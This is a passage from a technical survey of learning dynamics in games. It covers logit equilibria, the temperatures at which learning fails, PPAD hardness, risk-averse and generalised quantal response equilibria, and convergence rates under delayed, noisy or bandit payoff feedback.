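A barrier can exist even if the game has a simple pure equilibrium. In one of Compte's examples, three of the four actions form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and both players choosing the fourth is a Nash equilibrium that gives each a payoff of 1. Against the fourth action, the first action gives a payoff of θ < 1.

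| θ | Temperature at which learning stops | Probability of the fourth action there | Temperature below which play is stable again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | never | tends to 1 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.034 |

At θ = 0.9, lowering the temperature in stages works worse than starting at a temperature of 0.03 near the Nash equilibrium. The players would stay near the equilibrium at 0.03, but they can't get there by cooling gradually because they would have to pass through a range of temperatures where learning is unstable.

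A centipede game behaves similarly. Two players each choose one of 100 dates to leave, the pie grows with the date, and the first to leave takes 70% of it. Each player wants to leave just before the other, which moves the Nash equilibrium towards the earliest dates. Repeated logit responses converge for β up to 0.3, and at β = 0.3 the most likely date is 42. They cycle for β from 0.31 to 29.9 and settle near date 2 from β = 30. Compte finds that predictions of this kind fit experimental data from several games in which people depart strongly from Nash play, though fitting a variant of one game required adding a fraction of naive players.

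The barrier depends heavily on the learning rule. Compte notes that in generic games with no pure equilibrium the limit precision is always finite, and acknowledges that more gradual adaptation would raise it. The finite limit holds for full jumps to the logit response. In matching pennies, full jumps fail below τ = 1, but the regularised update with small enough steps converges at every positive temperature. In Shapley's game, full jumps fail below 1/3 and small steps below 1/6. So in zero-sum games the barrier comes from abrupt adjustment, while in games like Shapley's part of it remains however gradually people adjust.

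### Why no method is fast at every temperature

Shapley's game defeats a class of simple learners. A second obstacle applies to every algorithm, including central solvers that know the whole game.

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete. Roughgarden (2017) explains in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that this doesn't fit Nash equilibria. Because an equilibrium always exists and a proposed one is easy to check, finding one is, under standard assumptions, easier than solving an NP-complete problem.

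Christos Papadimitriou defined a more suitable class, *PPAD*, in 1994. It is based on a puzzle called End of the Line, which involves exponentially many points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, and two short programs compute the next and the previous point from any given one. Given a point with an arrow out and none in, the task is to find another point that has exactly one arrow. Such a point must exist, because the path from the given point never merges and has to end in a finite set. Following the arrows finds it, but may take exponentially many steps.

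PPAD is the class of search problems that translate into End of the Line in polynomial time. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if every problem in PPAD translates into it in this way, and *PPAD-complete* if it is also in PPAD. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem. Tracing the principal branch of logit equilibria resembles End of the Line because the path starts at a known point, uniform play, and is guaranteed to end, but its length has no general bound below exponential.

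Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that computing Nash equilibria is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to two-player games. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng then showed that finding even an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard if ε may shrink as a power of 1/m.

The Nash-gap bound extends this hardness to logit equilibria. If an algorithm could find a profile with a QRE-gap of ε/2 in every two-player game and at every temperature, in time polynomial in m, 1/τ and 1/ε, then running it at τ = ε/(2 log m) would give an ε-Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in m and 1/ε. Such an algorithm therefore exists only if every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

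Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, apply this reduction to games where one player is fully rational and the other plays a logit response. When λ = 1/τ is large enough, the equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium, so they conclude that computing it is PPAD-hard. Their introduction describes finding an ordinary logit equilibrium as tractable. That may hold for the games and temperatures that people solve in practice, but the same reduction shows that it doesn't hold for all temperatures.

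For two players with m actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the known results divide the temperatures as follows.

| Temperature | What the arguments show |
|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Easy: repeated logit responses converge at a linear rate, with about 2m² multiplications per round |
| Between 1/2 and a small constant divided by log m | Neither argument decides |
| A small constant divided by log m | No polynomial-time algorithm, under an assumption stronger than the hardness of PPAD |
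| A power of 1/m | PPAD-hard |

The third row comes from Aviad Rubinstein's result, which Roughgarden's lectures cover. If End of the Line requires nearly exponential time, then for some constant ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly m^(log m), and a known algorithm matches this running time.

Neither the contraction argument nor the reduction works in the second row. The contraction argument fails because games with several logit equilibria exist there. For the reduction, the problem is that at τ = 0.3 the bound τ log m exceeds 1, the whole range of payoffs, once each player has at least 29 actions, so a logit equilibrium at that temperature need not be close to a Nash equilibrium. The undecided range extends further towards zero as the number of actions grows.

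Zero-sum and potential games escape the hardness because of their structure. Their iteration counts are polynomial in 1/ε at any low temperature.

### Risk-averse equilibria

If a game has no helpful structure, one can change the definition of equilibrium. In *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) model players as averse to the risk from their opponents' randomness. In a *risk-averse quantal response equilibrium* (RQE), every player makes a smoothed best response to payoffs adjusted for this risk. Players aren't averse to their own randomness, because an equilibrium might not exist if they were.

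The model uses convex risk measures, a standard tool in finance. Using such a measure is equivalent to assuming that an adversary may replace the opponents' true strategies with worse ones for the player, subject to a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that if players are risk-averse enough relative to how noisy their responses are, an RQE is computable in polynomial time in every game with finitely many players and actions, and in every Markov game with a fixed number of stages. The condition doesn't depend on the payoffs. Players reach the equilibrium by no-regret learning in an adjusted game.

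The mechanism is easiest to see in a two-player case with entropy. Let A be the first player's payoff matrix, x its strategy and y the opponent's. The first player evaluates x by

(minimum over p of [xᵀAp + KL(y ‖ p)/θ₁]) + τ₁H(x),

where p is the adversary's replacement for y and θ₁ > 0 measures risk aversion. The second player has its own adversary and its own θ₂ and τ₂.

This turns two players into four participants. Each player and its adversary have opposite interests in the payoffs, so the payoffs cancel exactly as in a zero-sum game, whatever the two matrices are. The only connection that remains between the two sides is the adversary's cost KL(y ‖ p)/θ₁, through which the second player's strategy affects the first player's adversary. In the cancellation identity, this connection contributes at most 1/(4θ₁) times the symmetrised KL divergence between two versions of y, and the second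 player's entropy contributes −τ₂ times the same divergence. So the equilibrium is unique if

τ₂ > 1/(4θ₁) and τ₁ > 1/(4θ₂),

for payoffs of any size. This holds in Shapley's game at temperatures where ordinary logit learning never settles.

Under this condition, the risk aversion θ must grow without limit as the temperatures fall towards zero, and the penalty on the adversary disappears. In the limit, each player plays the strategy with the best worst-case payoff and ignores the other's incentives. That strategy can be found by linear programming, so the hardness result no longer applies.

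In the Battle of the Sexes from the potential-games section, the first and second players get 1.5 and 1 if both choose the first action, and 1 and 2 if both choose the second. In their worst-case strategies, they choose the first action with probabilities 0.4 and 2/3. The second player could then gain 0.53 by always choosing the second action instead. So the tractable equilibria don't approach Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls. They belong to a different model of behaviour, which people may or may not follow.

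Mazumdar and colleagues argue that people's play falls within the tractable range. For 13 two-player games from earlier experiments, they found parameters in that range that reproduce the average strategies to within 1%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model has four parameters, fitted separately to each game, and the data for each 2 × 2 game are only two probabilities. The fits do show that the tractable range extends beyond nearly random play.

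In 2025, Yizhou Zhang and Mazumdar derived conditions for uniqueness from monotonicity, as in the calculation above, and extended the result to infinite-horizon discounted two-player Markov games. In these games, the permitted levels of risk aversion and noise also depend on the discount factor.

### Generalised quantal response equilibria

In *Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) leave the payoffs unchanged and generalise the entropy penalty. Each player maximises expected payoff minus a smooth cost of its strategy, which can come from a general family of divergences, including Rényi and Wasserstein distances. When the cost is entropy, the result is the logit equilibrium. An equilibrium exists under mild conditions, and checking whether a given strategy profile is an equilibrium takes polynomial time.

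To compute it, the players use a smoothed version of the *Frank-Wolfe* method. This moves a strategy part of the way towards the best target under the current gradient, so it never has to project back onto the set of probability distributions. The players get noisy gradients from a simulator that plays the game repeatedly. Shukla and colleagues test the method on zero-sum and other games with up to 1,000 actions, where it needs fewer iterations than existing methods to reach the same Nash gap.

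They also claim that the generalised concept is easier to compute than logit or Nash equilibrium. Their convergence theorem doesn't support this for games in general, because it assumes conditions that make the equilibrium unique. Those conditions restrict the game or the strength of the penalty, as the thresholds for logit equilibria do. The hardness argument also applies when the cost function is bounded, because a small enough weight on it then makes every generalised equilibrium an approximate Nash equilibrium.

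Shapley's game provides a direct test. Suppose the cost is τ times the sum of f(π(a)) over a player's actions, for some smooth convex function f. Near uniform play, each player's response then shifts by 1/(τf″(1/3)) times the change in payoffs, and the eigenvalue test gives instability at every step size when

τ f″(1/3) < 1/2.

For entropy, f″(1/3) = 3, so the threshold is again 1/6. For the quadratic cost f(π) = π²/2, the second derivative is 1, so the threshold is 1/2. Changing the cost function changes the temperature at which learning breaks down but does not prevent the breakdown.

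## Learning from noisy, delayed or partial payoff information

Most of the theorems so far assume that every player sees its exact payoff vector in every round, including the payoffs of actions it didn't take. People who play a game repeatedly rarely get this information. A commuter, for example, learns the travel time only for the road they took that day.

Weaker information comes in several kinds, listed here roughly from the most useful to the least:

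- *Delayed vectors.* The player sees an exact payoff vector from an earlier round.
- *Noisy vectors.* The player sees an estimate of every entry that is correct on average but wrong in any one round. A player who knows its own payoff matrix and sees the opponent's action is in this position, because its payoffs against that action are an unbiased estimate of its payoff vector.
- *The player's own payoff and the opponent's action*, without the payoff matrix.
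- *The player's own payoff only.* Computer scientists call this *bandit feedback*, after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits.

Learning can still converge to a logit equilibrium at a linear rate when payoff information is delayed, but not when it contains random errors, because t noisy observations of a payoff determine its value only to within about 1/√t.

### Payoffs that arrive late

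Ao and colleagues also study OMWU on zero-sum polymatrix games when payoffs arrive late. OMWU uses the latest payoffs to predict the next ones. If those payoffs are k rounds old, the prediction is out of date and the players have to take smaller steps.

When the delays are random and long ones are exponentially unlikely, the last iterate still converges linearly in expectation to the logit equilibrium. But the permitted learning rate is proportional to τ, as it is for the plain update, so the iteration count grows as 1/τ² instead of 1/τ.

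If the delay is always k rounds and the players know k, they can correct for it. They use a larger learning rate η′ for the trial move than for the real one, chosen so that

1 − η′τ = (1 − ητ)^(k+1).

When ητ is small, η′ is about (k + 1)η, so the trial move covers the k updates not reflected in the old payoffs, plus the next one. This removes the dependence of the learning rate on τ but introduces a factor of (k + 1)² into the iteration count. The table gives the values from the theorems for two players, payoffs between −1 and 1, and τ = 0.01.

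| Payoffs | Largest learning rate | Iterations to cut the KL divergence tenfold, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.25 | 920 |
| Always 4 rounds late, corrected trial move | 0.008 | 29,000 |
| Randomly up to 4 rounds late, ordinary OMWU | 0.0000075 | 31 million |

In the hardest case, payoffs arrive in arbitrary order, each at most k rounds late. For this case, Ao and colleagues bound only the average distance from equilibrium over the run. The bound falls as 1/T over T rounds and grows with the number of players.

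### What noise does to the linear rate

*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) splits each regularised update into two halves. It considers two-player zero-sum games with payoffs between 0 and 1, where the players use payoff estimates that are correct on average. Each player first raises its old probabilities to the power 1 − ητ and rescales them. It plays the resulting strategy, then multiplies the probabilities by the exponential of the estimated payoffs. The players therefore collect payoffs against strategies that the entropy term has already pulled towards uniform play.

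Let D be the expected KL divergence from the logit equilibrium to the profile at the start of a round. The payoff terms cancel on average, as they do with exact vectors, and what remains is

new D ≤ (1 − ητ) D + η²V/2.

Here V bounds the expected value of Σ π(a) × (estimated loss of a)², summed over both players, where a loss is 1 minus a payoff.

With a constant learning rate, the bound stops falling at ηV/(2τ). A smaller η lowers this floor but slows the approach to it, so the players have to reduce η as they go. Setting η = 2/(τ(t + 1)) in round t gives

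D ≤ 2V/(τ²t).

For noisy vectors with entries between 0 and 1, V is at most 2, so D is at most 4/(τ²t) from the second round on, regardless of the number of actions. Because D is roughly the squared error in the strategies, the error itself is of order 1/√t, the same as the statistical error in the payoffs.

### Estimating a payoff vector from a single payoff

A player who sees only its own payoff can still construct an unbiased estimate of the whole vector. It divides the loss it received by the probability of the action it took, and it enters zero for every other action:

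estimated loss of a = (1 − payoff)/π(a) if the player took a, and 0 otherwise.

The player takes action a with probability π(a), so the average of this *importance-weighted* estimate is the true expected loss of a.

The problem with the loss estimate for an action a is its variance, which grows in proportion to 1/π(a) as the probability π(a) of playing the action falls. Suppose an action always loses 1 and the player takes it one time in a hundred. The estimate is 100 in one round out of a hundred and 0 in the others, which gives the correct average of 1 but a variance of 99.

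A positive temperature limits this, because a logit response gives every action some probability. With m actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, each action's probability is at least 1/(1 + (m − 1)e^(1/τ)), where τ is the temperature. With ten actions, this lower bound is about 1/68 at τ = 0.5 and 1/198,000 at τ = 0.1. The bound shrinks roughly exponentially in 1/τ, so the limit weakens as the temperature falls.

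The recursion above avoids this exponential factor. In V, the player takes action a with probability π(a), the squared estimate contains 1/π(a)², and the sum weights it by π(a) again. These factors cancel, so each action contributes at most 1, and V is at most m + n for players with m and n actions. This works because the estimates are losses, and a large estimated loss can only make a rare action rarer. A large estimated gain could multiply the action's probability by a very large factor.

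For τ up to 1, Fiegel and colleagues therefore prove that

expected KL(equilibrium ‖ profile) ≤ 2(m + n)/(τ²t).

This bound applies to the profile at the start of the round. The strategies the players actually use satisfy the same bound plus at most 2(log m + log n)/(t + 1). This is the clearest finite-time result for reaching a logit equilibrium from a player's own payoffs.

With ten actions per player and τ = 0.1, the bound falls below 0.01 after 400,000 rounds and below 0.0001 after 40 million. With exact payoff vectors, the theorem for OMWU guarantees the same accuracies after about 250 and 430 rounds.

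### Q-learning from samples

In 2005, Leslie and Collins introduced *individual Q-learning*, in which each player estimates its payoffs directly. Donmez and Sayin (2024), in *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations*, describe how it works. The player keeps an estimate Q(a) for every action, plays the logit response to those estimates, receives a payoff u, and updates only the action it took:

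new Q(a) = Q(a) + min(1, α/π(a)) × (u − Q(a)).

The step α decreases to zero. Dividing it by π(a) compensates for the player updating rare actions less often. With α = 0.01, the payoff estimate for an action with probability 0.05 moves 20% of the way to the received payoff each time the player takes that action, or 1% per round on average. For an action with probability 0.95, the estimate moves about 1.05% of the way each time, which also averages 1% per round.

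Leslie and Collins proved convergence to logit equilibrium in two-player zero-sum and two-player potential games. Donmez and Sayin extend this to zero-sum and potential polymatrix games with any number of players, where play converges with probability one. Their method also lets players use whatever they can observe. A player who sees some of its neighbours' actions keeps a running average of each one's past play and computes expected payoffs against those averages. It uses Q-learning only for the part of its payoff that comes from the neighbours it can't see.

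The method reduces to stochastic fictitious play if a player observes every neighbour, and to individual Q-learning if it observes none. Donmez and Sayin found in simulations that observing more neighbours speeds up learning considerably, but their theorem gives no convergence rate for either extreme. When players learn only from their own payoffs in games that are neither zero-sum nor potential, the conditions of Cominetti and colleagues guarantee convergence only at high temperatures and only in the limit.

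### Finite-time bounds for smoothed best responses

Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, add a finite-time analysis. In their method, a player's strategy moves a fraction β of the way towards the logit response in each round, averaging probabilities as in fictitious play. With exact payoff vectors, payoffs between −1 and 1 and at most m actions per player, the sum of what the two players could gain in the original game after K rounds is at most

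(1 − β)^K × (a constant set by the starting profile) + 2m²β/τ + 2τ log m.

The last term of the bound doesn't vanish as K grows, so the theorem doesn't show that play reaches the logit equilibrium at a fixed τ. The sum of the players' QRE-gaps would be zero at that equilibrium, but it contains the entropies of the players' current strategies, whose slopes become infinite as a probability approaches zero. Faizal and colleagues therefore measure progress by this sum without those entropies. Their measure is smooth enough for explicit bounds, but it stays positive at the equilibrium, which is why the last term remains. With τ and β chosen to suit the target accuracy ε, the method finds an ε-Nash equilibrium after on the order of m³/ε² rounds.

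When players see only their own payoffs, they also update Q-values with the Leslie and Collins step. (The paper prints this update with a minus sign, which would push the estimates away from the payoffs, but its calculation of the average update needs a plus sign.) The strategies have to change more slowly than the Q-values, by a factor of order τ³, so that the estimates can keep up with changes in the opponent's strategy.

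The variance of the estimates could ruin the bound here, because the lower limit on logit probabilities is exponentially small in 1/τ and τ is proportional to ε. An earlier analysis by Chen and colleagues gave a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε. But a strategy that moves only a fraction β per round keeps at least a fraction (1 − β)^k of each starting probability after k rounds. Learning takes about log(1/ε)/β rounds, up to constants, so a uniform starting probability can't fall below some power of ε in that time, which is far larger than e^(−1/ε).

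The resulting number of rounds is polynomial, of order m¹⁰/ε^(8+ν) up to logarithmic factors, where ν can be any positive number but smaller values give larger constants. For two actions and ε = 0.1, this is already more than 10¹¹ rounds before constants. The result matters because it shows that ordinary smoothed best responses can avoid an exponential bound without extra exploration.

### Potential games with bandit feedback

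In potential games, the known results mostly concern convergence in the limit. Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, in *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games* (2017), analyse exponential weights, which is the update at τ = 0. Its limit points are Nash equilibria, not logit equilibria. The update has no entropy term to keep probabilities positive, so players explore by playing uniformly at random with probability ε and following the exponential rule otherwise.

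With noisy payoff vectors, ε can be zero. In generic potential games, play then converges with probability one to a Nash equilibrium. If the limit is a pure equilibrium, the probability of playing other actions shrinks almost exponentially, provided the learning rate falls slowly enough.

With bandit feedback, the proof needs ε > 0, so that every action has probability at least ε/m and the importance-weighted estimates are at most m/ε times the largest payoff. For the same amount of distortion, this keeps probabilities much further from zero than entropy does. With ten actions, ε = 0.1 keeps every probability at or above 0.01, whereas entropy with τ = 0.1 allows probabilities two thousand times smaller. With ε fixed, play converges only to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but Cohen and colleagues also state a theorem for exact Nash equilibria in which ε falls to zero in step with the learning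 rate.

Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos showed in 2015 that, in congestion games with bandit feedback, a version of exponential weights with a penalty term converges to an approximate logit equilibrium. Their result does not include a finite-time bound.

### Rates for approaching a Nash equilibrium

A separate line of research concerns how fast the strategies in use can approach a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. These results are stated in terms of the duality gap in the original game. The algorithms use a regularisation penalty only as a tool and weaken it over time, so they don't settle at any one regularised equilibrium.

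The bound of Fiegel and colleagues for a fixed τ also implies a bound on the Nash gap. After T rounds, the strategies are within about 1/(τ√T) of the logit equilibrium, which itself has a Nash gap of order τ. Setting τ ≈ T^(−1/4) makes both errors of order T^(−1/4). Players who see only their own payoffs therefore reach a Nash gap of that order at round T, provided they choose T in advance.

That is much slower than the 1/√t rate available for average strategies, and Fiegel and colleagues prove that the difference is unavoidable. Their proof uses a game in which the first player tries to minimize its probability of losing, which is given in the table.

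| | Second player: first action | Second player: second action |
|---|---|---|
| First player: first action | 2/3 − c | 1/3 + c |
| First player: second action | 1/3 | 2/3 |

c is small in magnitude, and the first player doesn't know its sign. At the Nash equilibrium, the second player mixes 50:50 whatever c is, while the first player plays its first action with probability 1/(2 − 6c), so the first player needs to learn c. But against a 50:50 opponent, both of the first player's actions lose half the time, so its results contain no information about c.

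If the second player instead plays its first action with probability 1/2 + δ, the loss from the first player's first action differs by 4δc between the two possible games. The first player can tell the games apart only after the sum of δ²c² over all rounds reaches a constant. If the second player must stay within t^(−1/4) of its equilibrium strategy in every round t, the sum of δ² over T rounds is at most of order √T, so the first player cannot tell the games apart when c is much smaller than T^(−1/4).

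If only the expected gap matters, the second player can do slightly better by playing a lopsided strategy in a random fraction t^(−1/3) of rounds. The sum of δ² is then of order T^(2/3), and both players' errors are of order T^(−1/3). These two rates are the best possible when players don't see each other's actions.

Logit equilibria at a fixed temperature τ avoid this obstacle. A player's logit strategy depends only on its payoff vector, and an error of e in that vector changes the strategy by at most e/τ in total probability. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the actions a player uses all have equal payoffs, so the payoffs don't determine how to mix them.

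| What each player sees | Nash gap at every round t, leaving out logarithms and numbers of actions | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Exact payoff vector | 1/t | Averages of OMWU |
| Own payoff and opponent's action | t^(−1/2), with high probability | Repeatedly solving an estimated game |
| Own payoff only | t^(−1/3), in expectation | Random exploration with a shared random number |
| Own payoff only | t^(−1/4), with high probability | Mirror descent with a logarithmic penalty |

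The first row comes from *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Each player runs OMWU without entropy in private and plays the average of the strategies OMWU has produced so far. The private OMWU needs the payoffs against the opponent's latest private strategy. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the player can recover these by subtracting t − 1 times the previous payoff vector from t times the current one. The strategies played therefore converge, since a classical theorem guarantees convergence of the average strategies.

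With bandit feedback, multiplying by t also amplifies the noise. Cai and colleagues add a procedure that estimates the payoffs and reach a rate of t^(−1/5). They list t^(−1/7) as the best rate at the time for noisy payoff vectors. The t^(−1/4) rate in the last row is faster than both. It should also apply to noisy vectors whose entries stay within the range of payoffs, since a player can discard every entry except the one for the action it took.

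To reach t^(−1/3), Fiegel and colleagues have the players explore together in a randomly chosen fraction t^(−1/3) of rounds and otherwise play the average of the strategies from the exploring rounds. The players don't communicate during play, but they must share one random number at the start to explore in the same rounds.

The last row needs no such coordination. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, replace entropy with the *log-barrier*, which adds τ times the sum of log π(a) to a player's payoff. Its maximum has the form

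π(a) = τ/(c − r(a)), for a constant c that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The equilibrium under log-barrier regularization has the same form as the resting points of Abe and colleagues' mutation method with a uniform reference. The log-barrier also controls the variance of importance weighting better than entropy does, because the analysis weights each squared estimate by π(a)² instead of π(a). The weighted square is then at most 1 in every round, whereas with entropy it can be as large as 1/π(a) and is bounded only on average. This allowed Fiegel and colleagues to prove that the rate holds with high probability.

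They had also tried entropy regularization with τ falling as t^(−1/4) in their 2025 paper, but could not prove convergence. They explain that the logit equilibrium approaches its limit too slowly when the Nash equilibrium leaves some actions unused.

When players see each other's actions, the last iterate can converge as fast as the average iterate. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, prove a last-iterate rate of t^(−1/2) with high probability in this setting, even though the players don't know the payoff matrix. A simple method that estimates the matrix, plays the Nash equilibrium of the estimate, and mixes in uniform play with weight w achieves only t^(−1/4), no better than without seeing the opponent's actions. To sample a pair of rarely used actions, both players have to explore at once, which happens in a fraction w² of rounds.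 The estimation error is then about 1/(w√t), while exploring adds an error of w, and balancing the two gives t^(−1/4).

Eliminating bad actions doesn't work either. Hait and colleagues give a three-action game in which the duality gap of one pair of actions depends on an unknown payoff. The players observe that payoff only when they play other pairs, which are clearly bad. If they drop the bad pairs early, they never learn the payoff and can't tell how good the first pair is. Hait and colleagues' algorithm never drops an action. It runs in stages that double in length. In each stage, it solves the estimated game with a log-barrier added and plays that solution throughout, so the players update their strategies only about log t times in t rounds.

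### Regret against an arbitrary opponent

All of these results assume that every player follows the prescribed rule. Regret, a player's total loss compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, measures how well a rule does when the others may do anything. For a single player who starts from uniform play and uses OMWU with the falling learning rate from the previous section, 1/((t + 1)τ) at step t, Cen and colleagues prove an explicit bound on regret in the regularised game. With m actions and payoffs of at most M in absolute value,

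regret ≤ (1/τ)(log T + 1)(τ log m + 5M)² + 4M,

whatever the opponent does. The player still needs its full payoff vector against the opponent's strategy in each round.

Under this schedule, the private strategy in OMWU is exactly the logit response to the average of all past payoff vectors. Every round has equal weight, so after many rounds no single move by the opponent can change the player's strategy much. Cen and colleagues prove the result for OMWU and not for the predictive update, because methods that query payoffs more than once per round often have regret linear in T.

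In the original game, the entropy adds at most 2τT log m to this bound. As in the previous section, a τ of order √(log T/T) then gives regret of order √(T log T). With two actions, M = 1 and a million rounds, the best τ is about 0.016 and the bound is about 0.045 per round. The entropy removes the need to mix in uniform play, which an earlier version of OMWU required for such a guarantee.

The linear convergence theorem needs a constant learning rate, which can lead to high regret against a hostile opponent. Suppose the player in matching pennies who wins when the coins match uses OMWU with η = 0.1 and τ = 0.1. The opponent knows the player's strategy and always shows the side that the player is less likely to show. The opponent ends up alternating between heads and tails, and because OMWU assumes that each change in payoffs will continue, the player keeps favoring the wrong side. The player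 loses about 0.15 per round, although any fixed strategy would break even. After 100,000 rounds its regret is about 15,000, whereas the decreasing schedule guarantees at most about 3,200.

The decreasing schedule slows convergence when both players use the rule. The KL divergence shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per round, which equals t/(t + 1) under this schedule. Once η is small enough for the convergence theorem to apply, the product of these factors is proportional to 1/t. Each further tenfold reduction in the divergence then takes nine times as many rounds as all the rounds before it, whereas with a constant η it takes the same number of extra rounds each time.

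Ao and colleagues show that if every player uses OMWU with a constant learning rate, each player's regularised regret stays below a fixed bound for all time. In matching pennies with τ = 0.1 and the largest learning rate their theorem permits, this bound is about 8.
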